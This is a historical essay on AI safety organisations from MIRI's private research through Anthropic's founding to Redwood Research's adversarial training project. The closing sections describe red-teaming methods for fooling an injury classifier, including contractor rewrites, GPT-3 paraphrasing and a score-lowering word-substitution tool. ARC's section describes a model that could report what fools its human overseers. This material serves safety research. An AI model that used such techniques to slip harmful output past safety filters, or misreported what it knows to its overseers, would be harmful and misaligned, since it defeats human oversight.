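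He gave similar reasons for working apart from the rest of the field. He believed new concepts often come from small communities, and that most other people concerned about AGI were already busy with outreach or building up the field. He still recommended the safety teams at CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to people who wanted to work on alignment, calling them "top-of-their-class".

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism. Shlegeris warned in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that there were many questions about his technical work he could not answer. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy seemed useful, if only because others would learn what its consequences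 were.

The worry about helping capabilities research was reasonable. At about this time, OpenAI's safety staff were publishing work on human feedback and scaling, and both helped make OpenAI's models commercially successful. But MIRI gave up a valuable check on its mistakes, because outsiders could not review the new programme. In 2016 an outside reviewer had found gaps in the proofs of one of its papers, and Taylor had published clarifications. Donors now had to rely largely on trust in MIRI's staff. In 2020, when most of the research was private, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI up to then.

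### Growth and failure

MIRI had plenty of money for the new programme. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% came in cryptocurrency, which had soared in price. This included $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy provided only about a fifth of the total.

In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would start in February, bringing the team to 20. That implies a team of about 11 at the end of 2017. MIRI's spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019, and it expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020. It actually spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, largely because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took other precautions during the pandemic.

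Soares admitted in the same 2019 report that progress had been slower than he expected, which disappointed him. As an example of the team's advances, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He felt less confused every week and still expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

A year later he had changed his mind. In December 2020 MIRI (2020) published his statement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began different experiments.

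MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and did not expect their own next projects to resemble the research that was popular elsewhere.

The failure supports one of Christiano's arguments. He had doubted that safety researchers could out-invent the rest of the field, and a team of about 20 did not come up with a replacement for gradient descent in three years. But the failure is not much evidence that anyone can align a system trained with gradient descent, and MIRI thought both approaches might fail.

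Outsiders never saw the research, so they can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is closest to the truth. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another group might succeed with it, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try it again. Soares was also applying a very demanding standard. He wanted work with a real chance of getting the first AGI built on foundations that people could align, and no lab's safety team had clearly met that standard by 2020 either.

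### Who left the older nonprofits, and who joined them

Jan Leike moved from theory at a university to experiments at a company. He wrote his PhD on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, and joined DeepMind after a brief postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He kept ties to the older groups. He became a research adviser to MIRI in early 2017, according to MIRI (2017), and was still a research associate at FHI when he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018. The Future of Life Institute later interviewed him about why empirical safety research mattered and how it had led him to study how to learn rewards from people.

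Critch moved from MIRI to CHAI, a university research center, in 2017 according to his website and in 2018 according to the timeline of CHAI's history. He writes on his website that he works on extreme risks because many researchers are shy about discussing them, which leaves the subject neglected.

By 2020 Critch thought this was changing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he said it was becoming "okay and normal" for computer scientists to talk about how their research could go wrong. He guessed that at least 30% of the people he might meet at a big machine learning conference would acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's survival, or at least be open to the idea. He thought the figure would have rounded to zero six years earlier. This was a rough impression, and he noted that people were probably being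 polite to him. Very few of them wanted to work on the problem, but a university was a more welcoming place for someone with his interests than it had been in 2014. He later co-founded a company, Encultured AI, and cut his work at CHAI to about a day a week.

Evan Hubinger gave the fullest explanation for moving, although he moved after 2021. By the time he joined MIRI's staff in 2019, he had interned at OpenAI and co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on the danger that Soares had illustrated with evolution. He left for Anthropic about three years later. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he wrote that he wanted to be "closer to the action", because large language models were "getting quite scary" and he thought that working near them would improve both his theoretical and his empirical research.

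Amodei had made much the same case in 2016 for testing ideas on working systems. But Hubinger's beliefs about AI safety had not substantially changed. He had nothing against MIRI, though he thought it was too selective in its hiring. He was sure that Anthropic did some harm by improving its models and adding to the competition between labs, but as a pessimist, he thought it could make sense to take a risky bet on building advanced models to study them and influence other companies.

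Other researchers joined MIRI or stayed outside the industry labs. Jeremy Schlatter joined MIRI in 2019 after working at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a program that played the video game Dota 2. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen took leave from a PhD at Berkeley to join in June 2017, according to MIRI. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski stayed at MIRI and kept publishing on agent foundations. Stuart Armstrong was still at FHI in 2020, when he worked with Leike, Orseau and Legg of DeepMind on how an agent might manipulate the process by which it learns its reward. Shlegeris stayed at MIRI through the secret programme's best years, then left to help start Redwood Research, a new nonprofit.

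### MIRI's turn to policy and the end of FHI

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI hoped to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without such a halt.

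In 2018 MIRI had left outreach to others, partly because so many people were already doing it. Bourgon said it reversed that decision because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after ChatGPT's release than it had expected. At a US Senate forum he attended in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought the policy work would probably fail, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

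One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that its real advantage was in research. They thought technical evidence aimed at regulators and lab decision-makers would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Later in 2024, MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the group behind the programme it had announced ten years earlier. Abram Demski reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), after losing his job there. According to Longterm Wiki, MIRI still campaigns for a halt to AI development, and had a loss of $4.97 million for 2024 and net assets of $15.24 million.

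FHI closed in April 2024, for reasons that had little to do with the success of its research. In mid-2017 it was growing so fast that it took on 50% more office space, according to FHI (2017). But after Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring in 2020, the institute could not replace people who left.

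## The departure from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

In December 2020, the month MIRI gave up on its replacement for gradient descent, seven senior people resigned from OpenAI to found Anthropic. Several of them had helped build GPT-3. They wanted to keep training large language models, but under different leaders and with more emphasis on safety.

### Who left and who stayed

Dario Amodei announced the resignations at an all-staff OpenAI video meeting. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, described the meeting in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese report by 龙 on Roose's article, startled colleagues wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. OpenAI then removed the seven departing employees from the meeting, closed their email accounts and locked their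 laptops remotely. A few hours later, the seven held their first meeting as founders, with no computers, no data and no settled name.

OpenAI made the news public on 29 December. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2020) named only Amodei and referred to the others as "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". OpenAI expected their new project to "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman looked forward to working with them for years to come, and Amodei had told the staff meeting that everyone shared the goal of safe AI that benefits humanity. Outsiders learned little more, and the person who posted the news on LessWrong, under the title *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, asked whether anyone knew what the project was.

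Neuron Makers, an online book, names the seven founders and describes their work at OpenAI.

| Founder | Main work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Directed research, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and worked on safety |
| Daniela Amodei | Ran operations and built up the safety and policy teams |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws |
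| Tom Brown | Lead author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jack Clark | Policy |

Only Olah was mainly a safety researcher. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were best known for making language models larger or predicting the effects of doing so. Dario Amodei had done both safety and scaling work, and scaling laws had begun as a safety project, so the two groups are hard to separate. Still, describing the departure as OpenAI's safety team walking out is misleading, because the founders were also the people who best understood how to build the next GPT.

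Other OpenAI employees soon joined the Amodeis. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported at least nine, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the number at around 12.

Some safety researchers stayed at OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others, remained until 2024. He then moved to Anthropic and soon left for Thinking Machines, according to a LessWrong post, *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. OpenAI made safety a key part of Mira Murati's job as its new senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research.

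Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in January 2021 but did not join Anthropic. He wanted to work on the theory of alignment, which did not require a large model of his own, and soon founded a small nonprofit to do it.

### The terms of the split

The founders had prepared for months. In 2019, while Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, Kaplan suggested that those who cared most about safety should leave and start a company, according to 龙. During the final negotiations with Altman, the seven used a private chat channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many processors they would need, according to another Chinese report on Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

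Both sides consulted lawyers and settled the terms of what they called "the Divorce". The departing group could take some internal research documents and recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but then had to stop recruiting for a year. Each side also promised not to disparage the other in public, which matters for judging what they said over the next few years.

### The first $124 million

Anthropic announced its launch on 28 May 2021 with $124 million from investors, some of whom were already funding AI safety. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had also paid for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

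In the announcement, Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company". It planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems easier to steer, easier to interpret and more robust. It also planned to bring more human feedback into the development and use of these systems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term, but he also described its goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them. Anthropic therefore did not present itself as an institute that would only study safety, even though it had no product.

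Anthropic raised $580 million in its next funding round, in 2022, for what it called large-scale experimental infrastructure. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round.

### How the founders' reasons changed

At first the founders did not publicly criticize OpenAI. But in May 2021, Waters and Kruppa (2021) traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which had caused tension between research and commercial interests. Their article, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, is the best contemporary evidence that OpenAI's commercial turn was part of the reason the founders left.

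Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a July 2023 interview that appeared in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He described a group at OpenAI that believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that language models would keep improving almost without limit as developers used more computing power. The other was that scale alone would not give a model good values, so alignment work was also needed. The people who believed both "really trusted each other and wanted to work together". He did not criticise anyone at OpenAI, but his answer does not explain why the group had to leave to work together.

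In 2025 he told Big Technology that a company's leaders must have sincere motives, and that anyone working for insincere leaders is contributing to something bad, however good the technical work is.

Dario Amodei was more direct in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), when Emily Chang asked what had really happened. He said there had been valid disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He found it hard to stay because he felt he could not trust someone and saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and who did not share his vision.

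So Amodei's emphasis moved from a research plan to a judgment about people, though his reasons may not have changed. The promise not to disparage each other gave him a reason in 2021 to say less than he thought about OpenAI's leaders, and it makes the friendly statements of 2020 poor evidence that relations were friendly. His later statements also need caution, because in 2026 he had a commercial reason to criticise those leaders. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for customers and investors, and Hagey and Jin's history in To Vima describes an internal brand strategy of presenting Anthropic as the "healthy alternative".

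### What documents and other witnesses add

Roose obtained some internal emails and chat records from the time, which are more useful than recollections. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other executives about the idea of selling AGI to governments. According to 龙, he warned that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He therefore objected to the leaders' judgment three years before he left, but he stayed and led much of the work on GPT-3. This fits his later remark that disagreement was not enough to make him leave.

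Altman promoted Amodei to vice president in November 2019 and described the terms in an email to OpenAI's board. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei was to report directly to Altman and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Altman would hardly have put this in writing to his board if the quarrel had been only about safety research. Amodei had also complained that Altman played down his contributions, and he had fought to keep Brockman off the language model project.

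Most of the evidence for the distrust comes from people's memories. Amodei came to believe that Altman had misled him several times. One case concerned OpenAI's charter, which promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. This would most likely have meant letting the other project take over OpenAI, so in the talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not veto a takeover. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to 龙, Amodei believed that Altman had either given in to get the deal done or never asked. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the records of the negotiation.

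Two executives who stayed at OpenAI later had doubts about Altman too. Fortune (2025), citing an article by Karen Hao, reports that Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI". It also reports that Sutskever thought Altman was the wrong person to do so. Both worked closely with Altman and had not joined a rival, so their opinions support Amodei's general complaint, though they don't confirm any particular incident from 2020.

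Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) puts more weight on beliefs about the technology. In this account, Amodei and his co-founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so behaviour that another employee might have tolerated looked dangerous to him. This seems the best way to reconcile the different explanations, because employees who distrust their boss can tolerate it much more easily if they expect the company to build an ordinary product than if they expect it to build AGI.

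People at OpenAI give a different account. A spokesperson told Roose that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. According to 龙, some staff privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and accuse them of warning about AI while speeding up the race to build it. In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. Brockman wrote in a review of Daniela Amodei's work that she had abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way.

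Dario Amodei's demands during the final talks could support either version. He wanted to report directly to the board, refused to work with Brockman, and asked for the safety team to have a veto over new products. These conditions were reasonable if he distrusted Altman's judgment about dangerous technology, but they would also have given him much more power. 龙 reports that Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped that asking for it would force a compromise.

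### The argument for a lab of one's own

The founders' distrust explains why they left OpenAI. They could then have gone to a university or a nonprofit, and their reasons for starting a company that built large models were mostly technical. The argument can be put together from their statements and their plans:

1. Some important safety problems appear only in very large models.
2. Researchers outside the labs cannot train such models, or get enough access to the ones that exist.
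3. A group that wants to solve these problems must therefore build large models itself.
4. These models are so expensive that the group needs investors, and eventually customers.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy favored doing safety research alongside capabilities research. Anthropic's founders went further by planning to do both themselves.

There was good evidence by 2021 that size mattered. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls steadily as its number of parameters, N, grows. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) If data and computing power keep pace, the relationship is roughly

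L ∝ N^(−0.076).

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, so GPT-3 was about 117 times as large. The formula gives

117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70,

or an error about 30% lower. But nobody could work out from the formula what a model with 30% less error would be able to do. GPT-3's developers also trained a version with 13 billion parameters, which added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time. The full model managed it about 80% of the time. If arithmetic could appear that abruptly, so might an ability to deceive people or help someone make a weapon, and researchers who had only small models would not see it coming.

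The premise is weaker as a general claim about safety research. DeepMind's gridworlds and OpenAI's work on human feedback had already exposed reward hacking in small, cheap systems. Anthropic's early research is mixed evidence. When it announced its 2022 funding, Anthropic reported progress in reverse engineering the behaviour of small language models, but said it had only begun to understand one kind of behaviour in large ones. Its work on making models helpful and harmless did use large models. So in 2021 researchers could still do a lot with small models, although some questions needed large ones.

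The second premise was largely true. OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, but customers could only send it text and read what came back. They could not inspect the network, as interpretability researchers need to, or retrain it freely. Outside estimates put the computing cost of training GPT-3 once at around $5 million, more than CHAI's whole budget for 2019. In June 2021, a volunteer group, EleutherAI, released a model that anyone could inspect, but it had 6 billion parameters, about 3% as many as GPT-3.

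The technical argument supports working at a frontier lab, but it does not show that anyone needed a new one. Before December 2020, Amodei's group had better access to large models than almost anyone else because it had built them. The founders gave up GPT-3 when they left, and had to spend money and time to get back to where they had been. DeepMind also had a safety team and plenty of computing power. To justify founding a new lab, the group also had to believe that it could not do the work properly under OpenAI's leaders or anyone else's.

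Amodei may also have thought it mattered who built the most powerful systems first. Drawing on Roose's book, VandeHei (2026) describes him in *How to think about the AI gods* as believing that he is building something like the atomic bomb and has to get there before reckless people do. Amodei's hero, in this account, is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first urged his colleagues to keep the chain reaction secret and later helped start the Manhattan Project. This is one journalist's summary of another's interpretation, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei thought in 2021.

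The distinction affects how powerful Anthropic's models had to be. A group that only wants to study the problems of large models could learn most of what it needs while staying a little behind the leading labs, but a group that wants to beat less careful developers has to be at the front. Amodei has since given another reason for being there: trustworthy companies can put pressure on the rest to adopt the same standards. That also requires a company important enough for its rivals to notice. The nearer a safety-minded lab gets to the front, the stronger the charge that it is speeding up the race it worries about. Critics later made this charge against Anthropic.

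### Could it have been a nonprofit?

Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had to be a company with a business model because AI models were so expensive to create. In 2021 he had no business model. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," he told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. So the founders chose a company because investors could provide more money than donors, and they hoped to find a business later.

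How much they needed depended on what they wanted to do. In 2021 Amodei imagined a lab of about 50 people, according to 龙. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of them cost $400,000 a year and that the lab trained five models as expensive as GPT-3. The annual cost would be

50 × $400,000 + 5 × $5,000,000 = $45 million.

At that rate, Anthropic's first round would have lasted almost three years. Donors could probably have funded this spending too. It was four and a half times what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI each year, but Moskovitz and Tallinn both had the means and were willing to invest. A nonprofit of this size could have studied models like GPT-3 in detail without promising anyone a return.

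It could not have kept up for long, though, because a single training run ten times as expensive would have cost $50 million, more than everything else in the budget. In 2021, Amodei estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, a small fraction of what the leading labs now spend. Even that amount was about 80 times Anthropic's first round and more than twice the roughly $4 billion that Open Philanthropy had given to all its causes by late 2025. The founders were right that donations would not be enough if they wanted to be among those who built AGI.

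Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI turn from donors to investors in 2019, and had little reason to expect that they could raise enough from donors themselves. A company could also give its researchers shares, which would help it compete with Google and OpenAI to hire the same people.

The case for a company is good if the lab had to stay at the frontier, but much weaker if it only had to study large models. The founders seem to have wanted to do both from the beginning, since they planned to build and deploy more capable systems.

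### Public benefit company and trust

Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI had let commercial aims crowd out its mission, but they were about to take investors' money themselves. Hagey and Jin describe a long memo that Amodei wrote about this problem during his last weeks at OpenAI. He distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

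Anthropic is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to put shareholders' financial interests first, but Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form would help protect them from a lawsuit by investors if they delayed a profitable model because it seemed dangerous.

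The legal form does not force directors to delay anything. If they neglect the public purpose, members of the public cannot sue. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can, and they have the most to gain from higher profits. The legal form therefore protects leaders who want to put safety first but does little to make other leaders do so.

In September 2023 Anthropic announced a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors. Over time, they were to choose a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

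The trust's design avoids some of the trouble OpenAI had run into. Several of OpenAI's directors had worked there or, like Karnofsky, had close family on the staff. Anthropic's trustees are not supposed to have interests like these. The trust also leaves investors with ordinary rights over part of the board, so they know from the start how much control they are giving up. OpenAI, a nonprofit, had promised that it would not need investors and later took them on.

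But a trust can fail in some of the same ways as a board. Two months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and within a week a staff revolt had brought him back. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but not enough support among the employees and investors the company depended on. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a popular chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it also allows investors to weaken the trust.

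The trust also does not address Anthropic's dependence on large partners, a kind of dependence that had worried Amodei when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft. By late 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google had invested $3 billion, according to Kahn. Anthropic also relied on both for computing power. Amodei says he still calls for limits on selling chips to China, although some of the chip makers Anthropic works with disagree. That shows some independence on policy, but refusing to release a model that Anthropic's large partners want to sell would be a harder test.

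The company soon outgrew the lab of 50 that Amodei had imagined. It had about 2,300 staff by December 2025, and two months later he admitted that it struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). All seven founders still worked there in late 2025, so the trust among them that Amodei had described in 2023 had lasted. That trust was probably a stronger safeguard in the early years than anything in the company's legal documents, but outsiders could not check it, and investors and employees had once been asked to trust OpenAI's founders too.

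## New and older nonprofits take up machine learning experiments, around 2021

Anthropic's founders thought they had to build large models themselves to learn how to make them safe. Around the same time, a few nonprofits with much less money began experimenting on language models that others had built.

### Why small groups could now run experiments

By 2021 language models could continue a story or answer questions about one, and people outside the labs that built them could use them. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. EleutherAI published its GPT-Neo models that March, and Microsoft had released DeBERTa, a family of models well suited to sorting text into categories. Anyone could download GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, along with free code for fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on a new task. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so ten people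 could do it without a large company behind them.

Researchers had long debated whether examples could teach an AI system the boundaries of what people want, and how many it would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the debate had usually been purely philosophical, but models were now good enough to try it.

Money was also easier to find. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that funding for AI safety seemed plentiful, effective altruism was becoming more popular, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was near its peak. They recorded the conversation around mid-2025, relying on memories about four years old.

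In October 2021, staff at Redwood Research, a new nonprofit in Berkeley, guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work that existing models allowed. They could imagine ten or more projects as useful as the 2017 work on human preferences. They thought the labs might neglect ideas that looked promising in theory but were awkward to put into practice.

### Ought replaces its human participants

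Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, predated these models and changed its methods to use them. It wanted to know whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each answered by someone who saw only that part. If so, people might be able to supervise a system more capable than themselves by checking its reasoning one step at a time.

Earlier models could not read and write well enough to take part, so Ought used people in their place. In one experiment, programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle and left notes for the next person, who had not seen the puzzle before. This was slow, and the results were hard to interpret because a group might have failed either because nobody could have split the puzzle up or because one person had left poor notes.

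After GPT-3 was released, Ought concentrated on Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find scientific papers and extract their findings. Ought hoped to build it from small steps that people could inspect, so they wouldn't have to judge it only by its final answers. Elicit gave Ought questions from real users. But it was also a product that relied on other organisations' models, and its users wanted good answers whether or not the work taught anyone about alignment. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

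### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, left and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He wanted to find a training method that would work even in the worst case. He would propose a method and then look for any plausible story in which it produced a harmful system. One such story was enough to reject the proposal, so he could often test an idea in days, without training anything.

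ARC's first report, in December 2021, was about getting a model to report the information it has. Its main example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera, but a thief could put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information that the diamond is gone while everything looks fine on the screen.

The system's operators could train it to answer questions about the diamond, using cases in which they know the truth. But it could answer all of those cases correctly either by reporting its own information about the diamond or by reporting what a person watching the screen would believe. The answers differ only when people are fooled, and then nobody can grade them correctly. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces the first behavior.

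ARC's choice to start with theory suited the problem, since an experiment on a weak model would not show how a method works when the model understands far more than its supervisors. But Christiano's standard was very demanding. Shlegeris recalls in the podcast with Greenblatt that people at Redwood thought ARC might make enough progress within a couple of months to suggest a good overall solution, but this did not happen. ARC later took up practical work too, when Beth Barnes led a project there to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, which became the separate nonprofit METR.

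### Redwood's argument for a focused nonprofit

Redwood was the most ambitious of the new safety nonprofits doing machine learning experiments. It grew out of a project that its founders dropped in mid-2021, and by October it had ten staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive, Buck Shlegeris was chief technology officer and Bill Zito ran operations. Shlegeris had come from MIRI. Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky formed the board.

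Redwood wanted to find out how to make ideas from theorists such as Christiano work. Its leaders thought an organisation devoted only to alignment would produce more good research on it, much as start-ups are told to focus on one thing. They found it tricky to keep working on the problems most likely to matter for very capable AI, and thought some institutions would make this harder.

Redwood also recognised the usual argument for working at a lab, that labs have the leading researchers and newest technology. It therefore considered a lab a reasonable place for alignment research, with more predictable results but less chance of a great success. It was somewhat less enthusiastic about universities. One staff member speculated that if the field grew to a thousand people, 500 might work at organisations like Redwood and 300 at industry labs.

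Redwood had no plans to build advanced AI, so it needed the labs to adopt its methods. Its leaders assumed that a lab would use a safety technique if the pressure to do so outweighed the inconvenience. Redwood could reduce the inconvenience by testing techniques on a small scale and training people to use them. This was a sensible role for an outside group, but it would help only if the techniques worked and the labs took notice of them.

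### Teaching a story-writing model to avoid injuries

Christiano proposed Redwood's first project, which began in August 2021. Daniel Ziegler, who had been first author of OpenAI's paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 to people's preferences, led the team for most of the project.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explained the purpose of Redwood's work to Filan by dividing alignment into two difficulties, as Christiano does. First, people may be unable to tell whether an AI system's action is good. ARC worked on this problem. Second, even if people can tell, checking every action may require too many resources, and a single bad action could be catastrophic. Redwood worked on this second difficulty.

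Redwood Research needed a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. Shlegeris (2021) wrote in *Redwood Research's current project* that the aim was a model that never continued a story by describing an injury, but still wrote about as well as before. People can usually recognise an injury, but nobody can write a simple program that detects every description of one. The behaviour that people would want to forbid in a powerful system is similar in this respect.

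The team fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model on fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters. Given three sentences, the model produced a fourth. A second model, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, scored how likely each new sentence was to involve an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

The paid contractors who labelled the examples had to ask whether harm to vampires and the Terminator counted as injury, because damage to robots and skeletons did not. The team had also chosen its stories alphabetically by mistake, so most of them were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The model completed a character's answer to "What's your name?" with "Alex" about 70% of the time.

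A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still let through many injuries after a violent prompt, because the system keeps generating sentences until one is accepted. Suppose that 95% of the possible next sentences describe an injury, and that the classifier misses one injury in a thousand but accepts every harmless sentence. The share of accepted sentences that contain an injury is then

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 1.9%.

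If only 2.4% of the possible sentences describe an injury, about one in 40,000 of the sentences that the same classifier accepts will describe one. The project therefore needed a classifier that would remain reliable in the middle of a fight scene.

### Three ways of searching for failures

The main method was adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that a model misclassifies, add them to its training data with the correct labels, retrain it, and repeat.

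Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, started with 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. They then searched for failures in three ways:

- Contractors wrote their own stories, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 rephrased the contractors' successful examples. The team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier and had people check them, which added 12,514 examples.
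- Contractors rewrote existing violent passages with the help of a special tool, adding another 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. A contractor could click a word to see possible replacements, with those that lowered the score most listed first. The contractor then had to find a change that fooled the classifier without removing the injury.

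The researchers still needed people to judge whether a rewritten passage contained an injury, because they were trying to build a classifier that could do this reliably and did not yet have one.

### What adversarial training achieved

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a passage that fooled the classifier.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
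|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, though without the tool the true factor could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. The tool cut the time by about a third before the training and about two-fifths afterwards.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst sampled failure from the original classifier was a conversation about a character's injured hand that ended with "It's your only one!" The worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But this comparison is weak because a single researcher rated ten examples for each classifier.

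The filter barely reduced the quality of the writing. The team set it to reject anything with a score above about 0.2%, which discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. People still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, when 50% would have meant no loss. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, though, so a very cautious filter might do more damage in a task with only a few good answers.

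On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test of about 100,000 passages, the original classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, and so did the final one. Such a test can't distinguish between very reliable systems. If a system fails with probability *p* on each passage, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent passages is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below *p*, researchers would need to check about 3/*p* passages without finding a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million passages. Redwood's test had already required at least two people to label each of 100,000 passages. A practical alternative was to measure how long it took to find a failure, although this shows only how well a system resists the people and tools that attacked it.

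### Redwood admits that it fell short

Redwood originally wanted the project to produce a system for which nobody could find an injurious output. In September 2022, Redwood wrote that it "fell well short of that target" and that its first announcement had been too positive. It also said the work had advanced alignment much less than it had hoped.

By then, Thomas had used the tool to find much worse failures than most of the contractors had. In one, which took him about 40 minutes to find, a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

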